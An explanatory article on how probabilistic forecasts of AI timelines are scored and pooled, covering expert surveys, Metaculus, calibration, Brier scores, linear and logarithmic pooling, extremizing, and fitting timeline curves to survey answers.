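# Combining probabilistic forecasts about AI progress: pooling, consistency checks, scenarios and their pitfalls

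## What a forecast about AI is, and what it means to combine many

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates, stated as dates or probabilities, of when AI systems will reach particular abilities and what will follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Published forecasts now also come from online platforms, standing panels, small modelling teams and AI systems. Combining forecasts can mean either pooling many people's answers to one question into a single number or curve, or joining the answers to different questions into one picture.

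The forecasts available in late 2026 for the year in which AI will match human workers range from 2027 to 2098. Most of these dates come from a handful of sources.

The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. About once a month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated catastrophic risks. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter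 a forecast and see the crowd's combined forecast. The AI Futures Project is a small team that publishes forecast dates based on its own models and judgment, and its members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. AI forecasting systems are language models that developers set up to answer the same kinds of questions, and Metaculus runs tournaments for them.

The ESPAI dates below appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the 2024 survey. The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the AI Futures Project's dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary.

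| Source | Event | Date of the answers | Central year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researcher good enough to replace a company's human ones, if nobody deliberately slows development | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI system | 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2026 | 2030 |
| ESPAI | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
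| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| ESPAI | Machines better and cheaper than people at every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

The seven years in the table average 2046, but that date doesn't correspond to any single event that forecasters were asked about. The rows differ in the event, the people asked, the conditions attached and the age of the answers (AI Impacts published the December 2024 responses only in September 2026). The widest gap in the table between two answers from one source is 56 years, and both answers come from a single survey. Forecasts also differed widely earlier in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the spring, reported dates in the 2030s from prediction markets and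 computing-power models, and 2047 from the most recent large expert survey then available.

Analysts can get different dates from the same survey answers, depending on the choices they make. The best-known date from the 2023 ESPAI is 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same data, merging the question about tasks with the question about occupations and pooling the answers differently, and arrives at 2073.

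### A forecast that someone can score

A scoreable forecast needs a question, a deadline, a probability, and resolution criteria, the test that will settle the question. "AI will soon transform the economy" may be true, but nobody can mark it right or wrong because it has no deadline or resolution criteria. Resolving a question means applying the test and recording a yes or a no.

The criteria for judging a forecast matter more than they seem to. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 3.9% thought it impossible to build. All of them were given the same definition: a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The poll is small, but if specialists can disagree about whether AGI already exists,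 then "AGI by 2030: 60%" is hardly a forecast until someone specifies who will judge it and by what test.

For its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves yes if more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. This rule is clear enough to score, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

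A single probability is not enough to answer a question that begins with "when", so forecasters use a cumulative curve (CDF), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. In practice they give a few points on the curve. Grace and colleagues asked each ESPAI respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through each set of three, and averaged the curves. Their combined 2023 curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date became the headline, but it leaves out the early part of the curve, which matters most to anyone making plans for the next few years.

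A curve can also be summarized by a single date in more than one way. The median is the year by which the curve reaches 50%. The mode is the single most likely year, and it comes earlier than the median when the curve has a long tail of late dates. Many readers of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took the title to be the team's median year for AGI. The team later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

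LEAP's 2050 needs more care still, because it is a conditional forecast: the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Panelists first gave the chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and the median expert put it at 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that it would. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Dropping the assumption means multiplying each of these by 0.8:

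- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

So the panel's even-odds year falls between 2050 and 2065, not in 2050. Linear interpolation puts it around 2057 or 2058, though this is approximate because the product of two median answers need not equal the median of the products. Other rows of the table also contain conditional forecasts that are easy to misread as unconditional. Lifland and colleagues give their date on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so anyone who thinks a slowdown fairly likely has to mix in a later set of dates for that case. Metaculus has questions beginning "Five years after AGI", on employment, growth, extreme poverty and extinction, and the answers describe only futures in which AGI arrives.

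### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two standard ways to judge a forecaster once questions resolve. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a probability of p happen in about a fraction p of cases.

- A forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, and 10 of them happen: well calibrated.
- The forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, and 25 of them happen: the "20%" was really worth 50%.

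Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who knows that a fifth of the events in some category happen, and answers 20% for each one, will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

The Brier score picks up that difference. It is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome o counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not: (p − o)². Lower is better, and a permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies a painful example. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would crack a major open problem in mathematics, of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that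 settles one of those prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

- Todd's 7%: (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86.
- A forecaster who had given 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

If no such proof had appeared by the deadline, the scores would have been 0.005 and 0.36, reversing the ranking. The score on one question is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster, so people average scores over many questions.

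Squaring the distance rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from reporting 70%. Reporting 100% to sound confident gives a worse expected score of 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. If the score used the plain distance instead, reporting 100% would give the best expected score.

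None of this helps yet with the large AI questions, because a forecast of "no by 2047" cannot be scored before 2047. In the meantime, analysts can score the early part of a forecast curve, or score the same forecasters on nearer-term questions about benchmarks and revenue, and hope that skill at those carries over.

### Pooling: many people, one question

Pooling, or aggregation, turns several people's forecasts on one question into a single forecast. The case for pooling is that individual errors mostly cancel when forecasts are averaged. Suppose 25 people estimate next year's score on a benchmark, and each is typically off by 10 points, some too high and some too low, for unrelated reasons. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, here to 10/√25, or 2 points.

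Averaging cancels forecasters' errors only when those errors are unrelated. If all 25 forecasters also assume that progress will be slower than it turns out to be, and this lowers each forecast by 8 points, the average will be 8 points too low as well, and would be with 25,000 forecasters. A big survey can hide this shared error because its margin of error looks so small. Grace and colleagues caution that the band around the combined curve in their chart was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because four times as many people had answered, not because their views had moved closer together. A large sample gives a precise estimate of what researchers think on average, but it doesn't show how far that average is from the truth.

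A weaker guarantee holds even without independence. An averaged forecast never gets a worse Brier score than its members get on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. Suppose three people give an event 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.337. The average of their forecasts is 50%, which scores 0.25. Both figures would be the same if the event had not happened. The gap of 0.087 equals the spread of the three forecasts (the mean squared distance from their average). The averaged forecast can easily do worse than the best member, who scored 0.01 here, but it is hard to know beforehand who that will be.

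### Joining: different questions, one picture

Pooling gives one good number for each question, on topics such as computing power, benchmark scores, the automation of AI research, economic growth and risk. But planners usually want to know how these outcomes are related. For example, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey that tied economic outcomes to the speed of AI progress. In the fastest scenarios, growth could reach rates not seen since the Second World War while labour force participation fell.

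A full answer would be a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of outcomes. The separate probabilities do not determine it, as an example with two events shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance to a burst of AI progress in the next few years, in which two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that they also gave a 40% chance to a second event, the milestone of AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long research projects. Each column of this table is consistent with both probabilities.

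| Outcome | Never together | Unrelated | Burst only with milestone | Using the 18% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone and burst | 0% | 3.2% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Milestone, no burst | 40% | 36.8% | 32% | 32.8% |
| Burst, no milestone | 8% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Neither | 52% | 55.2% | 60% | 59.2% |

If the milestone happens, the chance of a burst is 0% in the "never together" column, 8% if the events are unrelated and 20% if a burst comes only with the milestone. More polling on the two separate questions would not narrow that range, but a conditional forecast does. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% for futures in which AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects. Since 18% of 40% is 7.2%, the chance of both events is 7.2%, which fixes the last column. The forecasters may not have noticed another implication: if the milestone has a 40% chance, the chance of a burst when the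 milestone doesn't happen is only 0.8 in 60, a little over 1%.

The range gets much wider with more events. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of AI risk. They rated 18 of these as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the forecasts run to 2030. If each of the 18 has exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) when they are independent, 10% when they always occur together, and up to 100% under other patterns of overlap. The researchers said that nobody should merge the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the underlying scenarios may interact.

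Asking the experts for the whole joint distribution would have been impractical, because eighteen yes-or-no risks have 262,144 possible combinations. Anyone who wants to estimate the joint distribution has to collect a few well-chosen conditional forecasts and make assumptions about the rest.

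## Averaging probabilities for a single event

The simplest pooling problem has one yes-or-no question and a handful of probabilities. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 80% and 99% that an AI system will pass a particular benchmark by the end of next year. Their plain average is 89.5%. Another standard rule gives 95.2%, and a correction that some researchers apply to that result raises it to about 98%. The difference is easier to see in the probability that no system passes, which is 10.5% under the plain average and about 2% under the corrected rule.

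### Four basic rules

The plain average is a linear pool with equal weights. In general, for forecasts p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 80% means 4 to 1 and 99% means 99 to 1. The rule is to raise each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight, multiply the results, and turn the product O back into a probability:

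O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, then P = O/(1 + O)

With two equal weights, O = √(4 × 99) = 19.9, and P = 19.9/20.9 = 95.2%. Taking the ordinary average of the log odds and converting back to a probability gives the same result, hence the name.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. The trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. With only two forecasts, the median equals the linear pool, 89.5%, and trimming would leave nothing to average. The table below therefore adds three more people, who forecast 30%, 90% and 95%, and its trimmed mean drops one forecast from each end.

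| Rule | 30, 80, 90, 95, 99% | Lowest changes to 3% | Highest changes to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 78.8% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 88.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

The two pools differ in the last column. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% is claiming ten times less doubt, yet the linear pool barely changes, while the logarithmic pool moves by four points. That sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has inside knowledge of the benchmark results, but harmful if they typed 99.9% because it feels like "yes". The median and the trimmed mean protect against the second case by ignoring extreme forecasts, including well-informed ones.

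In practice, people combine these rules. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, trims the extreme forecasts and then takes the geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In January 2023, this method gave about a 28% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030.

The choice between linear and logarithmic pools often matters little. In a simulation of 100,000 groups of ten forecasts, they typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lay mostly between 10% and 90%. When the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference reached 18 points.

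### Why the geometric mean needs rescaling

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds can give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For forecasts of 80% and 99% that a system will pass, the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 89.0%. The same forecasters put the chance of no system passing at 20% and 1%, which have a geometric mean of √(0.20 × 0.01) = 4.5%. The two results add up to only 93.5%.

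Dividing both numbers by their sum fixes this and gives 0.890/0.935 = 95.2%, the same as the logarithmic pool. Without the division, the answer depends on how the question is worded. "Will a system pass?" gets 89.0%, while "Will every system fail?" gets 4.5%, which implies a 95.5% chance of a pass. Both answers are biased towards "no", and this bias explains an odd result in the Metaculus data discussed below.

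### What each rule preserves

Theorists have tried to choose between the rules by listing properties a good rule should have. The linear and logarithmic pools differ on two of these properties.

External Bayesianity means that updating before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose a disappointing test result comes out, and both forecasters agree that it is four times as likely if no system passes as if one does. Each should divide their odds by four. The first forecaster's odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%, and the second's fall from 99:1 to 24.75:1, or 96.1%.

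- Linear pool: updating first and then pooling gives 73.1%. Pooling first and then updating gives 68.1%.
- Logarithmic pool: both orders give 83.3%.

Under the linear pool, the final probability depends on whether the organiser closed the survey before or after the news, even though everyone agrees on what the news means.

Marginalisation means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. It only matters when a question has three or more outcomes, such as when "a system passes" is split according to which of two companies achieves this first.

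| | Company A first | Company B first | Nobody | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Forecaster 2 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 99% |
| Linear pool | 39.5% | 50% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42.1% | 50.4% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

The linear pool still gives 89.5%. The logarithmic pool has dropped from 95.2% to 92.5%, though neither forecaster has changed their probability that a system will pass. It dropped because they disagree about which company will do it, and logarithmic pooling penalises outcomes on which forecasters disagree. If both had divided their probability of "yes" between the companies in the same proportions, the pooled figure would have stayed at 95.2%.

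No rule that combines several people's forecasts passes both the merging test and the updating test. On questions with three or more outcomes, the only rules that pass the merging test are weighted arithmetic means, sometimes with a fixed distribution mixed in. These fail the updating test whenever two people who disagree both have weight, as the difference between 73.1% and 68.1% shows. The only way to pass both tests is to copy one forecaster and ignore the rest.

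The median does worse than either pool here. On a yes-or-no question, the medians for yes and no add up to 100%, but on a question with several outcomes, the medians can add up to much more or much less. If three forecasters each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, every median is 10% and the total is 30%. Metaculus warns users that the crowd forecasts within a group of linked questions need not sum to 100%.

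A third property concerns zeros. If one forecaster gives an outcome 0%, the logarithmic pool gives it 0% too, whatever the other forecasters think. Genest and Zidek, who reviewed the field in 1986, called such zeros vetoes, and critics have usually counted them as a serious defect. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, turn the complaint around. Take four equally likely possibilities. Ann learns that the truth is 1 or 2, and Bob learns that it is 2 or 3. Both report honestly:

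- Ann: 50%, 50%, 0%, 0%
- Bob: 0%, 50%, 50%, 0%

Someone with both people's information would be certain of possibility 2. The logarithmic pool gives it 100%, because it assigns zero to any possibility that either person has ruled out. The linear pool gives it 50% and leaves 25% on each of two possibilities that one of the two people knows to be false.

Baccelli and Stewart prove more generally that when people start from the same prior probabilities, receive true private information and report their resulting beliefs, geometric pooling can match the answer of an ideal reasoner who learns from all the reports. Under their assumptions it is the only rule that does, while linear pooling fails except in trivial cases. But forecasters of advanced AI plainly don't start from the same priors, and someone who enters 0% for AGI by 2030 has not ruled it out the way Ann ruled out possibility 3. So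 the argument for geometric pooling holds up better among careful people who differ mainly in what they have read, and is much weaker for an open survey.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two people each get an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each person forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When the clues conflict, the linear pool gives 50%, which is right. When both people forecast 80%, the pool also gives 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time, because the clues are independent and their odds multiply to 16 to 1 (4 × 4).

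The general result follows from variances alone. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast, so the covariance of the *average* forecast with the outcome is the average of the forecasters' variances. The variance of the average forecast is smaller than that whenever forecasters disagree, because their differences partly cancel. A given change in the average forecast therefore goes with a larger average change in the outcome. In the example, the ratio of the covariance to the variance is 0.09/0.0612 = 1.47, and multiplying the average forecast's distance from 50% by that factor turns 80% into 94%.

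This caution can help. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that linear pooling spreads forecasts out, which is useful when the individual forecasts were too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites similar evidence for overconfident forecasters. If the two people above habitually exaggerate and say 94% whenever their clue is worth 80%, their average when they agree is 94%, which is correct. Their exaggeration cancels the caution of averaging in this example, but in practice the two errors may not be the same size.

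### Extremizing and the overlap of information

Extremizing corrects the caution by pushing the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power d greater than one. The best d depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model this overlap in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*.

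In one simple model, a line of length one represents everything that will decide the event. Each point on the line adds a small random push towards yes or no, and the event happens if the pushes sum to more than zero. Each forecaster sees part of the line. A forecaster who sees none of it says 50%, and one who sees all of it says 0% or 100%. The benchmark for the group is an imaginary forecaster who sees every part that at least one member sees. This forecaster knows more than any member and so will usually be more confident than any of them, but an average can't be more confident than the most confident member.

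The model works with probits, a scale much like log-odds, on which a probability becomes a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The average probit of 80% and 99% corresponds to 94.3%. Suppose each forecaster sees half of the line. The best pooled forecast then depends on how much of that half they share:

| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also has | Multiply the average probit by | Pooled forecast |
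|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.08 | 95.7% |
| 75% | 1.23 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 1.63 | 99.5% |

If the forecasters shared all their information, they would have given the same answer, and the multiplier would be one. Satopää and colleagues also show that extremizing the average probit is more likely to help than to hurt whenever forecasters don't all know everything the group knows, though in particular cases the right correction can be in the opposite direction. The model also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, and they acknowledge that experts often aren't.

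Panelists forecasting AI questions probably share much of their information, since they read the same benchmark results and model announcements. An extremizing factor suited to people with separate sources would push their average too far toward 0 or 1.

### A factor for when nobody knows the overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that holds up without knowledge of the overlap. They let an imaginary adversary pick who knows what, subject to one condition: each additional forecaster's information must be worth less the more the others already know. For k forecasters, the factor that gives the best guarantee in their proof is

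d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

which gives 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five, 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3, about 1.73, for large crowds. It stops there because it is a compromise. If the forecasters' information were entirely separate, a much larger factor would be right, and if it were identical, none at all.

They measure how much a method improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement that someone with everyone's information could achieve. With two forecasters, picking one at random secures at least 50% of it, averaging secures 70.6%, and averaging then extremizing secures 76.0%. With five, the figures are 20%, 33.6% and 41.2%. These guarantees can fail without the condition. Suppose two people each know the result of one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both say 50%, so no formula can recover the answer from their forecasts, even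 though their combined information determines it.

Their rule pushes the average away from the prior, the estimate one would make before seeing any forecast:

pooled forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

With a prior of 50%, the running example gives 89.5% + 0.29 × 39.5% = 101%. The theorem concerns forecasts of quantities that have no ceiling, such as GDP growth. Forecasters who want to use it for probabilities apply the factor to log-odds instead, which is sensible but not covered by the theorem. In the example, the odds of 19.9 to 1 become 19.9^1.29, or about 47.6 to 1, and the pooled forecast is 97.9%. For a large crowd with the same average log-odds, the factor would be 1.73 and the pooled forecast would be 99.4%.

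The result depends on the prior. Raising the odds to a power amounts to assuming a prior of 50%. If systems had passed comparable benchmarks 90% of the time, the forecasters' 95.2% would be only modestly above that prior, and the same rule would give 96.2%. With a prior of 97%, the rule lowers the forecast to 94.5%, because the forecasters' information evidently made a pass less likely.

Unlike the other rules, extremizing can also change a probability that all the forecasters agree on. If two forecasters both say 80%, the pooled forecast is 85.7%. That increase is hard to defend if they read the same article. If they relied on separate evidence, it is a step in the right direction, though still well short of the 94% in the example of the two clues.

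### How the rules have done on real questions

One of the two main sources of evidence is the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast international politics, scored them with the Brier score, and paid them $150 for taking part regardless of accuracy. Statisticians compared pooling rules on 69 of its questions, with about 1,300 forecasters. The plain logarithmic pool beat both the linear pool and the median, and an extremized version beat all three on the Brier score. The best extremizing factor was somewhere in a wide range, between 1.16 and 3.92, and the analysts estimated it after the outcomes were known, so it may not fit new questions.

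A 1978 experiment found no such advantage. Eleven groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the linear and logarithmic pools did about equally well. But the probabilities in that experiment lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules hardly differ.

The figures below come from the other test, which uses 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

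| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, prior 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, prior 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Logarithmic pool, old and new forecasts counting equally | 0.130 | 0.410 |

All rows but the last give newer forecasts more weight. Of these questions, 36% resolved yes, and a forecast of 36% on every question would have had a Brier score of 0.230.

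Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did as well as the factor of 1.55 that the analyst had tuned to these questions. This is the best evidence for their factor, because the formula was not fitted to the data. The row with the 36% prior overstates the method's performance, because nobody knew that share until the questions had resolved.

Extremizing by more than this failed. On about 850 questions from the same site, a factor of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.115, against 0.116 for the plain logarithmic pool) but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. Without the extra weight on newer forecasts, both scores got worse. The reason is that a factor of 2.5 turns 90% into 99.6%. If the event then doesn't happen, the log score for that question rises from 2.3 to 5.5, and it takes many small gains on other questions to offset that.

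Crowd forecasts may also need less correction than they once did. The Metaculus crowd was underconfident before 2020 and became better calibrated afterwards, and correcting for underconfidence makes forecasts worse once it is gone. On 330 of the more recent questions, the uncorrected rules performed about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.090 for the logarithmic pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the linear pool.

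Surprisingly, the geometric mean of probabilities without rescaling beat the logarithmic pool in the first Metaculus comparison, scoring 0.114 against 0.116. This rule is inconsistent because its probabilities for "yes" and "no" can sum to less than one. It probably did well because Metaculus users at the time tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", and the rule offset that bias by lowering the probability of "yes". When the analysts swapped "yes" and "no" in every question, it performed much worse. A forecasting researcher who had suggested the rule as a correction for crowds with this bias later reran the comparison, found that the advantage had disappeared, and withdrew the recommendation.

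### Weighting by recency and track record

Giving newer forecasts more weight made the largest difference between otherwise identical rules in the table. It improved the logarithmic pool's score from 0.130 to 0.116, more than twice the gain from switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool. This makes sense for a site where people forecast once and may never come back. A probability someone entered before a major model release probably isn't the one they would give now.

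Metaculus's headline number, the Community Prediction, is a median weighted by recency. The version used in the tests above numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen forecasts hold about half the total weight. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half the total.

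Take four people who say 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. From oldest to newest, the weights are 14%, 21%, 28% and 37%.

- If the 80% is the newest forecast and the 99% the oldest, the weights from the bottom are 37% and then 65%, so the median is 90%.
- If the 99% is the newest and the 80% the oldest, they are 14%, 34% and then 63%, so the median is 95%.

The same four forecasts produce different combined predictions depending on which way forecasts seem to be shifting. As a safeguard, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. It also lets people withdraw forecasts they no longer believe and excludes bots by default.

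Metaculus doesn't weight this number by track record. Until November 2024 it also published the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and then extremized the result. The Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate overall. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for it and 0.108 for the weighted median. A longer comparison in *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127, with larger differences in some categories, including AI.

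Track records can still help where they are long and the questions similar. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies a weighting scheme to all four years of the Good Judgment tournament, with 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions. Each forecast's weight depends on how recent it is, how accurate the forecaster has been so far, and how often the forecaster has updated on that question. The combined forecast is then extremized by a factor of 1.5. Accuracy counts only questions that had already resolved when the person made the forecast, and scores are standardised within each question so that nobody gains by choosing easy ones. The paper takes its settings from earlier work instead of tuning them to the data.

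*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) took the first thirty forecasts on each question and compared the mean and median of all thirty with those of the best-ranked twenty or ten. The median of all thirty generally beat the mean. Dropping the lower-ranked forecasts improved the mean more readily than the median, presumably because most of the bad ones already had little effect on the median.

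For the biggest AI questions, which have not resolved yet, track-record weights would have to come from nearer-term questions about benchmarks or revenue.

### Which rule for which situation

The logarithmic pool is a good default for a yes-or-no question when the forecasters are careful, have thought about the whole problem, and differ mostly in what they know. It has the better record on both data sets. It needs some protection against forecasts of zero. On a question with several outcomes, the organiser has to settle the list of outcomes before pooling, because splitting an outcome changes the pooled probabilities.

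Extremizing the pooled forecast is reasonable when the group's past forecasts were too cautious or its members clearly draw on different sources. In either case, a factor between about 1.3 and 1.7 is easier to justify than a larger one. For a panel of AI researchers who all follow the same news and have no resolved questions of the same kind to check against, it is probably safer not to extremize.

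The median suits open polls, where some of the extreme answers come from people who misread the question or didn't take it seriously, and nobody can tell which ones. If the organiser can identify the bad answers, removing them and combining the rest with the logarithmic pool keeps more information than taking the median. A trimmed mean is a compromise between these two approaches, but it doesn't help against a faction large enough to survive the trimming.

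The linear pool is defensible for forecasters with a history of overconfidence, and for questions with many outcomes where the parts have to add up. It is correct when the forecasts come from models with competing assumptions, exactly one of which is true. Suppose the 80% comes from a model that assumes progress continues through larger language models, and the 99% from one that assumes it requires a new kind of architecture. If each assumption has an even chance of being the true one, the ordinary rules of probability give the event a probability of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 99% = 89.5%. The logarithmic pool's 95.2% would be a mistake here, and extremizing would make it worse, because the models give probabilities under alternative assumptions rather than separate evidence about the same world. The weights in such a pool are the probabilities of the assumptions, which someone has to supply. When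 the assumptions overlap, as those of real AI models often do, the calculation no longer applies exactly, and choosing a pooling rule again requires judgment.

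## Averaging forecasts of when something will happen

A forecast of when something will happen is a curve giving the probability that it will have happened by each date, so pooling these forecasts takes more steps than pooling probabilities for a single event. The organiser has to fit a curve to each person's few answers, then decide whether to average the probabilities at each date or the dates at each probability. The most thorough test of these choices is Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis, for AI Impacts, of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The survey answers are old, but they still show how much the method alone can change the forecast date.

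### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's two main questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when they can do the same for every occupation. Half the respondents gave the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

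A year cannot be averaged with a probability, so the analysts needed a curve for each person before they could combine the two halves. Curves also make different rounds of the survey comparable, because "20 years ahead" falls in a different calendar year each time.

The survey's original analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma distribution is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time, so it can match two points exactly but usually misses a third.

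Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Counted from the start of 2026 to the end of each year, these dates are 2, 9 and 20 years away. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches only 69% by the end of 2045 and doesn't reach 75% until 2052.

When a curve can't match all three points, the loss function determines how much each miss counts. The original analysts minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that this often produced a curve that matched two points well but was barely influenced by the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to less than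 0.1%.

Squared error allows this because it penalizes a ten-point miss equally anywhere on the scale. Moving someone's forecast from 90% to 99.98% is penalized about as much as moving it from 50% to 60%. Under the log loss, which Adamczewski recommends instead, the penalty for the first miss is over 25 times the penalty for the second. He also tried "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points exactly.

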